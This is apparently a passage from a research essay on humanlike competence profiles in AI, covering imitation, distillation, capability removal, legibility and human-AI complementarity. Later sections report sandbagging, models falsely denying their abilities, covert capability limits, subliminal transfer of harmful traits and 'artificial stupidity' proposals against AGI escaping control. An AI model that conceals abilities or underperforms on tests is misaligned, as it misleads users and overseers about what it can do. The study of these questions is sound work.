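Later chess models extend the method. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the nine models with one that covers different skill levels, and checks that its predictions change coherently from one level to the next. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, which also models how long people think and when they resign.

Chess shows that imitation can reproduce where people go wrong, given enough records. Few other kinds of work leave such records, though the recordings of human thought that Mineault and colleagues propose might help.

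### Copying choices in psychology experiments

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025) applies imitation to a much wider range of behaviour. The researchers assembled Psych-101, a dataset of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each experiment in ordinary language and trained a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what participants chose. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters.

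Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the untuned Llama model and nearly all the specialized models psychologists had built for particular tasks. It gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the untuned Llama and 57% for the specialized models. It also predicted well when the experiments were changed, for example by putting a new story around the same decision.

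A model can learn to predict people's choices without acquiring their limits. The model Centaur was trained on many human choices. *Science* reported in 2025 that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues had tested its short-term memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people can usually recall about seven.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that matching people's behaviour shows that a model thinks like a person, and recommends examining the training data closely before interpreting the scores. How the model reaches its answers matters less to users, provided it fails where a person would. But if Centaur has learned regularities in a set of experiments without acquiring the human limits that produce them, its resemblance to people may disappear on unfamiliar tasks, as the memory test suggests.

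Researchers can also train a model to copy specific kinds of human mistakes. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) generates examples of faulty reasoning that lead from a student's misconception to the resulting wrong answer. Training on these examples made models better at simulating students' answers and at inferring the misconception behind an answer. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student had barely lowered its score, so training seems to achieve something that an instruction doesn't. But Ross and Andreas wanted models that could simulate students to help teachers, and their results don't show that a model makes more humanlike mistakes when it is trying to answer correctly.

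### Distillation and reasonable mistakes

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the standard version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Raising it softens the probabilities, which means that it spreads them more evenly over the answers. The student then learns to minimize

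loss = −Σᵢ qᵢ(teacher) · log qᵢ(student)

Developers often add a second term that measures the student's errors against the correct labels. Suppose a teacher model is given a picture of a cat and assigns scores of 5 to "cat", 3 to "dog" and −1 to "truck".

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 4 | 55% | 33% | 12% |

An ordinary label gives the student only the answer, "cat", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "dog" would be a more reasonable mistake than "truck". Distillation can therefore influence the kind of errors a student makes, which is one way a profile can be humanlike.

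The teacher can also be a group of people. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected about 50 judgments on each of 10,000 small pictures and trained classifiers on the full distribution of answers. If 80% of people see a cat and 20% see a dog, a classifier that is 99% sure of "cat" has a loss of 0.93, while one that gives the same 80/20 split as people has a loss of 0.50. If the only label were "cat", the overconfident classifier would have the lower loss, 0.01 compared with 0.22.

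Training image classifiers on people's answers, so that they were uncertain where people were, made them better at classifying pictures from other datasets and harder to fool with deliberate alterations. But people had to judge every training picture dozens of times, which would be impractical for the billions of examples that large models need.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found a way around this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with people's choices of which of three pictures was the odd one out. Given a sheep, a goat and a white sofa, a person would probably pick the sofa, while a model that relied on colour might pick the goat. The researchers fitted a teacher model to these choices, used it to generate choices for a much larger collection of pictures, and distilled those choices into several existing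 vision models.

The resulting models agreed with people's similarity judgements more than the originals did, and their uncertainty was closer to people's. They also got better at learning categories from few examples and at handling unfamiliar kinds of images. This is the best evidence that developers can make a large model more humanlike without reducing its accuracy. But it concerns similarity between pictures, and a model that groups animals as people do may still fail to recognize an animal that people all recognize.

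### What a student picks up from its teacher

Distillation doesn't always transfer what the developer wants. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller language models on ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged about 70% of the smaller models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. They had copied ChatGPT's confident style more than its accuracy.

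This makes a profile harder to judge, because users who see an expert's manner will expect an expert's knowledge, and style can spread across every subject after training on a few. The imitation models did improve on question answering when the researchers gave them many examples of that task. A developer who wants to transfer a competence profile would therefore probably need examples from every area that matters. Today's models are much stronger than these imitation models, and a more capable model may learn more from the same answers.

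Students can also pick up traits that nobody intended to teach. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

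The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A developer who distils from a close relative of the student should therefore check the student for traits beyond the abilities and errors in the training examples. These experiments tested preferences and harmful behaviour, so they don't show that a whole competence profile would transfer in the same way.

### Removing one skill while others grow

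Developers can limit a single skill by leaving material out of training. According to "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, October 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. A likely reason the reduction was not larger is that breaking into computer systems depends on skills that also have ordinary uses, such as reading code, finding bugs and planning several steps ahead. A model that improves at all of these can work out much of what the removed documents would have taught it.

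The removal had a larger effect on failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test. But the published scores don't show which tasks the model now fails. If it lost specialized knowledge but kept its general skills, it might fail some easy attacks that depend on a particular trick and still succeed at difficult ones it can reason out. The removal would then have made the model more jagged.

This result comes from one model and one test, so the proportion could be very different for other skills. Removing facts about an obscure subject should work better, because a model can't deduce most of them from its other knowledge. Developers will find it hard to hold a skill at a human level if it shares its foundations with many others that are improving. An ability that seems to be missing may also be hidden rather than absent, which is a separate problem.

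### An untested proposal

Nobody appears to have trained a general-purpose language model to have human correlations between skills and then tested whether users predict it better. Existing studies cover parts of this. Maia reproduces human choices, but its tests, like Centaur's, measured how well the model predicts people and did not check whether people can predict the model. Muttenthaler and colleagues changed how models judge similarity but did not ask users to forecast the models' mistakes. Vafa and colleagues measured users' forecasts but did not retrain a model to fit them.

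Developers would also need to choose the training target carefully. A single model can't have the correlations that describe differences between people, so a more workable target is the share of people able to do task A who can also do task B. Exam records could supply this for school subjects, because they show which questions each student got right. If 98% of students who solve a certain calculus problem can also add fractions, a model that solves the problem but can't add fractions has a gap that users won't expect.

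Developers could search for such gaps and train the model on the missing skill. This would improve the model's weakest skills without copying people's mistakes, and it would need much less data than Maia did. It would work best if training on one skill also helped with similar tasks, but the models that learned the chess ranking couldn't even reverse the statements they had learned.

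## What a humanlike profile would cost

If a model can do calculus but can't add fractions, developers could bring its competence profile closer to the human order of difficulty either by teaching it fractions or by making it worse at calculus. Only the second change would reduce what the model can do.

The delegation example from Dreyfuss and Raux shows how large the difference can be. People get 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI gets 66% of each. A developer could make the AI's profile humanlike, in the sense of fitting the ability model, by either raising its score on the easy questions to 96% or lowering its score on the hard ones to 14%.

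| Change to the AI | Easy questions | Hard questions | Best arrangement | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 66% | People do the easy questions, AI the hard ones | 72% |
| Raise the floor | 96% | 66% | AI does everything | 81% |
| Lower the ceiling | 66% | 14% | People do everything | 50.5% |

Improving the AI on the questions it is weakest at adds 9 percentage points. Making it worse on the questions it is strongest at leaves it worse than people at both types, so there is no longer any reason to use it.

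### Repairing failures on easy tasks

Repairing failures on easy tasks mainly takes effort, and much of that effort goes into finding them. If a model fails one easy question in a thousand, a developer has to try about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The developer has to repeat this search for every other kind of task that people find easy.

Fixing simple mistakes takes effort that could have gone into new abilities, but the two often improve together. When Mordig and colleagues gave a small model practice, its results improved on both the longest and the shortest word problems. In tests by Vendrow and colleagues, more capable models also made fewer mistakes on simple questions.

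Training that removes one error may introduce another. Developers can penalize new errors during training, as Bansal and colleagues did, but may have to accept slightly lower accuracy.

Limiting how capable a model can be at a task makes sense when the ability itself is dangerous, as when Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data. It is much harder to justify if it only helps users predict the model better. A more realistic trade-off is to accept somewhat lower accuracy in return for work that people can check or build on.

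### The price of solutions people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues measured this kind of sacrifice at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

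The researchers then tried a different kind of training, which proceeds in rounds. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model, the prover, earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The next round trains the verifier on the sneaky solutions, so the same tricks stop working.

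By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before training. But the model's accuracy had risen only about half as much as it did when the researchers rewarded correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively.

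A loss of accuracy that large could cancel the benefit of easier checking. Out of 100 problems, the checkable model gets 40 wrong and the more accurate model gets 20 wrong. If readers miss 20% of the checkable model's wrong solutions and 40% of the other's, they miss eight errors in both cases, and the more accurate model has solved 20 more problems.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the loss in accuracy, because their model had to use the same text to solve the problem and to justify the answer. Kim and Lee gave these jobs to separate models. A solver works out the solution, and a translator rewrites it so that a small verifier can check it. Training rewards the translator for being convincing when the solver is right and penalizes it for being convincing when the solver is wrong.

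The solver alone was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the solver with the translator on 56.9%. A model that Kim and Lee trained by a method similar to the older one was right on 22.3%, though they note that it may have done badly because it wrote its proof without reasoning first. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Still, the result suggests that much of the loss in accuracy is avoidable.

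Some newer models reason accurately and in a way that weaker models can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models, accuracy and usability were weakly negatively correlated (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but second to last in usability, while Kimi K2 Thinking was third in accuracy and first in usability. The study tested usability only on small language models, so people might rank the 12 differently.

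Legibility concerns how a model presents a solution, so a translator does not change which problems the model can solve. But it may help people catch the errors that result from the model's competence profile.

### Chess engines that adapt to a weaker partner

Some systems have to leave work in a state that a less skilled person can continue. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) studies this problem with teams of one strong and one weak chess engine. Before each turn, a coin flip decides which engine moves, and the two can't consult each other. The weak engine on both teams was the version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100, and the opposing team's strong engine was Leela. In this game, a brilliant move can be a mistake if the weak partner has to follow it up and can't.

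The researchers built three engines for the strong role, and all three beat Leela's team. The most successful looked two turns ahead and allowed for the chance that a weak player would be moving. Its team scored 66.5%, counting a draw as half a win, but the engine itself scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another engine scored 0.5% in ordinary chess.

In the team game, the best engine's own moves were only slightly worse than Leela's, lowering its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points compared with 1.16. Its partner's moves lowered that chance by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. But part of the engine's advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which wouldn't help in work without an opponent.

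Being weak and humanlike was not enough to make a good partner. In a variant of the game, the strong engine names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. Maia playing alone scored 40% against a team of Leela and Maia. The successful engines gained by anticipating Maia's moves, which is different from playing like Maia.

Engines built for Maia did not adapt well to every partner. The best engine's median score fell to 53.3% when its partners were models of 23 individual players, and engines built for Maia lost when partnered with a weakened traditional engine. All the partners were programs, so the benefit to human players is still unknown. But a program could limit the loss of strength by using the compatible engine with a partner and the stronger one when playing alone.

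### Why partial resemblance may be worst

A model could also resemble people in its representations, the internal patterns that determine, for example, which pictures it treats as similar. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that both very humanlike and very unhumanlike representations can help a model learn.

Their argument imagines a teacher describing a new object by saying whether it is more like one familiar object or another. Let ε be the share of such comparisons on which the learner would give the opposite answer to the teacher. The minimum number of comparisons the learner needs is then proportional to

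1 / (1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε))

With no disagreement, this factor is 1. It rises to 1.9 at 10% disagreement and 5.3 at 25%. At 50%, the answers carry no information, so the learner can't learn from them. Above 50%, the factor falls again, because the learner can flip the answers if most are known to be reversed.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this prediction on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The most humanlike models were best at learning new categories from a few examples, and the least humanlike did better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared in tests on unusual pictures. The table shows average accuracy for groups of five models.

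| Test pictures | Most humanlike | Middle | Least humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The gaps were smaller with two other measures of resemblance, but the order was the same. The theory may not explain the right-hand column, because a vision model is unlikely to judge similarity in reverse. The models also differed in design and training, and resemblance predicted only about a fifth of the variation in how well they learned from one example.

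Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that making an unhumanlike model somewhat more humanlike could therefore make it worse. But they compared different models, so their results can't show that this happens when a developer changes one model. When Muttenthaler and colleagues made vision models more humanlike, the models got better at learning from few examples. So a model can closely resemble people without losing accuracy, at least on pictures of everyday things. Sucholutsky and Griffiths don't expect this to hold in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where people's sense of what is similar is a poor guide.

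### The cost of a warm manner

Making a model sound more human is much easier than changing its skills, but it can also make the model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on answers rewritten in a warmer style. On questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

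This finding is about the models' manner rather than their skills. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that got worse at general knowledge. Training two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style caused little or no loss of accuracy. People, too, soften hard truths for someone who is upset, so the warm models had arguably picked up a human weakness. But training for warmth didn't fix any failures on easy tasks, and it gave users more reason to expect humanlike competence.

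### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

A person who checks an AI system's work is most useful if they notice what the system misses. A humanlike profile could reduce complementarity, the gain from combining a person and an AI that make different errors.

Suppose a reviewer and an AI each err on 10% of cases, and an error survives only if both err on the same case. If their errors are independent, 1% of cases end in error. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share is

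p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. More than five times as many errors survive, although neither the reviewer nor the AI has become less accurate.

However, a higher correlation is harmless if it comes from the AI no longer failing at easy tasks. Suppose an AI makes five errors on easy items and five on hard ones, and the reviewer catches all the easy errors and three of the hard ones. If the AI stops making the easy errors, the reviewer still misses two errors, the same number as before.

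| AI's errors | Caught by the reviewer | Surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 easy, 5 hard | 8 | 2 |
| 5 hard, after the developer repairs the easy failures | 3 | 2 |
| 10 hard, if the errors move from easy items to hard ones | 6 | 4 |

After the repair, the AI makes fewer errors. The reviewer misses a larger share of them, but no more in total than before. The AI and the reviewer lose complementarity only when the AI makes new errors where the reviewer is also weak, as in the bottom row.

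Supporters of a humanlike profile can reply that checking an answer is different from producing one. Reviewers know where people tend to make mistakes, so they may catch a familiar error even if they might have made it themselves. The comparison depends on the share of the AI's errors that reviewers miss, which is 10% in the example with independent errors and 55% in the example with correlated ones. If reviewers instead missed 40% of strange errors, because nobody thinks to look for them, and 20% of familiar ones, then an AI that erred on 10% of cases would leave 4% of cases wrong after review with strange errors and 2% with familiar ones.

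The existing evidence doesn't settle which is more realistic. A reply about baby food to a question about car seats is easy to spot, but Zhou and colleagues found that people often accepted plausible wrong answers. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people use such advice, reports that people recognize and use AI advice more when it complements their own expertise. That is a reason to keep AI different, but it has more to do with using good advice than with detecting bad advice.

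To test whether reviewers miss more humanlike errors or more strange ones, researchers could plant both in the same kind of work, equal in number and potential harm. They would give reviewers equal time for both and count how many of each they missed. The experiment should include reviewers who have used the system for months, because strange errors may become familiar.

### How different human and machine errors are

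*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much people and machines can add to each other's judgments. People and several image classifiers labelled 4,800 pictures, many blurred by visual noise. The researchers then combined the judgments in pairs, using a statistical model that accounted for each judge's confidence.

Combining the judgments of two equally good judges multiplies the strength of the evidence, relative to its noise, by √(2 / (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their judgments. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers, and only about 0.4 between a person and a classifier. By this formula, adding a second person strengthens one person's evidence by about 8%, while adding an equally good machine strengthens it by about 20%. If the machine resembled people as closely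 as they resemble each other, its contribution would fall from about 20% to about 8%.

Pairs of a person and a classifier were often more accurate than pairs of two people or two classifiers, but not when the classifier was much worse than the person. The mathematics also shows that a higher correlation between person and classifier reduces the pair's accuracy only if the two are close enough in ability. Losing complementarity is therefore a serious drawback where people and AI perform about equally well, and a much smaller one where AI is far ahead.

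### Whether people benefit from the difference

A statistical model can give each judgment the right weight, but people often don't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

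The tougher comparison is the right one for judging complementarity. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that someone working with a more accurate AI can beat their own unaided performance just by accepting all its advice, which makes it unclear why the person is needed.

When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with two tasks that Cabrera and colleagues tested using the same experimental design.

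| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. On the bird pictures, the person and the AI together did far better than either alone, which they couldn't have done if they had failed on the same pictures. On the hotel reviews, people overruled the AI too often when it was right, and anything they knew that the AI didn't was not enough to make up for those mistakes.

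Losing complementarity would therefore do less harm in practice than it could in principle, because people often fail to benefit from it. This failure may partly reflect the design of the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same studies and finds that most gave participants little opportunity to learn. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been right, though the evidence is tentative. If feedback does help, teaching users this way would make it more valuable for AI to fail in different places from people.

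The same problem arises when one AI system checks another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues asked nine language models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found that the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

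Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Training every model towards the same human profile could strengthen this tendency, and both human and AI reviewers might then miss the remaining errors.

### What uneven abilities are good for

Some researchers see jaggedness as a resource. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models to propose as many ideas as they could for 155 open scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Each model continued until it repeated itself or stopped making sense. Different models did best in different fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed matter physics and weaker in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in neuroscience. Teams of models produced more ideas than any single model.

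The researchers counted distinct, coherent ideas but didn't test whether any of them would work. Some teams of models also used more computation than a single model. More importantly, the benefit came from differences between models, and a model can be unusually good at neuroscience without failing at easy tasks. The result is a reason not to train every model to have the same strengths, but it doesn't show that failing at easy tasks is useful.

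In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues more broadly against designing machines to imitate people. A machine that does what workers already do can replace them, which weakens their bargaining power, while one that does what people can't makes their work more valuable. He also argues that imitation limits progress. If inventors in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, people would have had plenty of clay pots but none of the medicines and machines that came later.

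Brynjolfsson is concerned with machines' abilities, not the kinds of mistakes they make. His argument clearly counts against limiting AI to human abilities, because abilities that no person has are the most likely to add something new. It also suggests that fixing an AI's failures at easy tasks might harm workers even if it benefits customers, an effect that accuracy figures don't measure. If an AI fails at some easy parts of a job, the employer still needs a person to do them, but may not need that person once a developer fixes the failures.

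### Who would pay if rivals did not

Competition makes any loss of accuracy harder for a developer to accept. If a company trains its model to write checkable solutions and the model scores 20 points lower on a mathematics benchmark, buyers can see that loss more easily than they can see how many errors readers caught because the solutions were clear. A rival that trained only for correct answers would look better and might win the customers, even if its model caused more harm in use.

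Part of the benefit may also depend on what rival developers do. Someone who uses a humanlike model for a year may come to assume that any AI capable of hard work can also do easy work. If they then switch to a rival's jagged model, they could trust it too much. A humanlike profile would therefore be most useful if most systems had one, but each developer would have to pay for its own.

Improving a system's weakest skills is easier to reconcile with competition, because it makes the product better for everyone who uses it. But developers may gain little from fixing the last few failures, because they stop using tests that models have nearly solved, and further improvements on easy questions barely change the results they advertise. Customers with a lot to lose from a single error, such as hospitals and banks, have more reason to pay for those fixes than people who use a chatbot for free.

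Developers would probably lower a system's peak ability only if a rule applied to all of them or a buyer would pay more for a less capable system. They have much less reason to do so if they can keep the original system at full strength and use a translator to make its solutions checkable, or a separate engine to work with weaker partners.

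## Whether a humanlike profile would deceive

A developer who keeps a system at full strength but has it perform at a human level in public is hiding what it can do. Turing (1950) considered such a machine in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that the interrogator could identify the machine by setting arithmetic problems, because it would never get them wrong. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

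Turing's sample dialogue seems to contain a deliberate error. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* argues that Turing put the error there deliberately. It is also a very human error, because forgetting to carry a 1 produces it. Turing thought a faulty machine might give itself away by choosing an unsuitable type of mistake.

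Chatbots later used the same trick. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes Eugene Goostman, a program that convinced 33% of a contest's judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English, so judges were more willing to excuse its typing errors and gaps in knowledge.

Turing's interrogator knows that one of the players is trying to fool them, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with their taxes has no reason to expect deliberate mistakes.

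### Why an ability might be missing

Whether a humanlike competence profile deceives people depends on how the developer produces it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with multivariable calculus and gets a poor answer or none. The model may never have learned the subject, or the developer may have removed the ability. Or the model may still have the ability but hold back, with or without telling the user.

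| The ability | What the user sees | What the user concludes | Is the conclusion true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acquired | A poor answer | It can't do this | Yes |
| Removed | A poor answer | It can't do this | Yes |
| Withheld openly | A refusal | It won't do this | Yes |
| Concealed | A poor answer, or "I can't" | It can't do this | No |

To deceive people is to deliberately lead them into a false belief, and a humanlike profile plainly does that only when the system hides abilities it has. Maia, a chess program, plays like an amateur because it learned from amateurs' games. An opponent who takes it for a weak player is right. The developers could have built a stronger program, but choosing not to teach a skill doesn't misrepresent anything.

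Removing an ability is not deceptive as long as the ability is really gone. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but the model kept most of its hacking skill, so it would have been false to announce that the model could no longer hack.

Open refusals leave users with a true belief if the wording is clear. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's rules for its models, a user asks for the full lyrics of a copyrighted song. The model declines and offers to discuss the song's themes. But many of the sample refusals in that edition begin with "I can't", which could mean that the model is unable to help or that its rules forbid it. Few people would misunderstand a refusal to explain how to build a bomb, but on a less obvious subject a user might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill.

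In June 2026, Anthropic briefly adopted a policy of having Claude Fable 5 give deliberately weakened answers to requests about building the most advanced language models, without telling users when it did so. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the card's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". But when users hit the limits on cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic openly switched them to a less powerful model.

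Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the limits caused an outcry among researchers, including safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologized within about a day and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would go to an older model, and users would see a notice each time.

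This answered the charge of deception but not every complaint. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

The original policy was public, but a user who had read about it still couldn't tell whether it had affected a particular answer. This concealment also makes a model's competence profile harder to learn. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions, the safeguard weakens ten of the answers, and the model fails nine of the other 90 for unrelated reasons. The researcher sees 19 poor answers and concludes that the model fails about a fifth of the time. If the ten restrictions were visible, the researcher could exclude those answers and find the correct failure rate of 10%.

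### Telling "can't" from "won't"

Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* begins with a parent whose toddler keeps asking for raisins. Instead of refusing, the parent tells her there are none left. The child can't tell whether the parent is unable or unwilling to give her more, and users of AI systems are often in the same position.

The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it could draw various things with text characters. It said it could draw a cat and a mango, but that it lacked the ability to draw a bomb. In about three-quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects they tried, the model said it could draw the pleasant one but not the unpleasant one. The reverse never happened. Someone who asked only about the bomb would have concluded that the model had never learned to draw.

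In another test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had spent hours operating a computer, including browsing Wikipedia. When a researcher asked a new copy to find photographs of them online, it replied that it couldn't access the internet. Asked to click Firefox, it clicked the text editor next to it.

These are old models, and the researchers don't claim to know how often this happened or why. Nobody had set out to make the models deny their abilities, so it isn't clear that anyone was deceiving the user, but the user would still have ended up with a false belief.

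*AI Sandbagging* reports that developers can also train a model to do badly on chosen tests while it keeps the ability being tested. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* compares such underperformance to the Volkswagen scandal. The company's diesel cars reduced their emissions during official tests but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

A low score therefore can't prove that a model's abilities stop at a human level. A developer who claims they do should have to provide other evidence, such as training records and access for outside testers.

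### Why partial likeness may be worst

Even a completely open developer could mislead people by making a system only partly humanlike. People who use an obviously strange system know they have to check its work, but as a system becomes more like a person, they may take each similarity as a sign of others. A user who sees it make familiar mistakes in algebra may expect it to notice an impossible result, ask about an ambiguous question and know when to stop, as a competent colleague would, even though it may do none of these things.

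An improvement could do harm. Suppose users give each of three systems 1,000 easy tasks, and checking an answer always reveals any error in it.

| System | Errors | Share of work users check | Errors they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously strange | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Partly humanlike | 30 | 20% | 24 |
| Almost fully humanlike | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |

The partly humanlike system makes fewer than a third as many errors as the strange one, but users leave eight times as much of its work unchecked, so more than twice as many errors get through. In general, a partial improvement does harm when trust grows by a larger factor than errors fall by. But users also do 700 fewer checks, which may justify 14 more errors if the errors are trivial.

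Nobody seems to have used a series of increasingly humanlike systems to test whether trust would grow faster than reliability as a system improved. There is some evidence that trust can exceed reliability, since people in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment expected too much of ChatGPT on the easiest questions. But that experiment didn't vary how humanlike the system's errors were, so it can't show that trust would grow faster.

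The problem is hard to avoid because developers repair failures gradually, so any system moving toward a humanlike profile will be partly humanlike along the way. Developers can reduce the danger by publishing the remaining failures and by not advertising a system as humanlike while its profile is still uneven.

### Systems that already seem human

The opposite argument is that jagged systems already mislead people because they seem human. Developers often design AI systems to mirror people, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this makes users more likely to project human strengths and weaknesses onto them. Participants in their delegation experiment were less likely to over-adopt an AI presented as a black box. If a chatbot's manner suggests that it has a person's strengths and weaknesses, giving it those traits would make the impression true.

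Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe Google's 2018 demonstration of Duplex, a system that made an appointment by phone and said "uh" during the call, as people do. It didn't need to say this to make the appointment. When a person says "uh", the listener can often tell that the speaker is unsure or looking for a word. Duplex's "uh" sounded like hesitation but gave no indication of how likely the system was to make a mistake. The sound would be useful if a system made it only when it was likely to fail.

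This argument supports repairing a system's failures on easy tasks, because that makes the user's assumption correct. It doesn't support hiding abilities that exceed people's, since that would replace one false impression with another. Giving the system a plainer manner would also take less work than repairing it.

A humanlike competence profile would correct only one of the impressions that a humanlike manner creates. Users may also believe that a chatbot cares what happens to them, or that it would feel bad about giving harmful advice. A system that failed where users would expect a person to fail might strengthen those beliefs.

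### Limiting AI for safety

Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose deliberate limits for a different purpose, to keep artificial general intelligence from greatly exceeding human abilities and escaping control. They call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task if its designers have limited it to match human ability. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) summarizes the approach and adds, as a further reason for it, that a system far beyond human ability might become unintelligible to people.

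Some of the limits Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose concern hardware. They would restrict the system's working memory to two or three items and make it take longer over decisions with more possible outcomes, as people do. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia is about 12 gigabytes, and a system with instant access to all of it would know more than any person.

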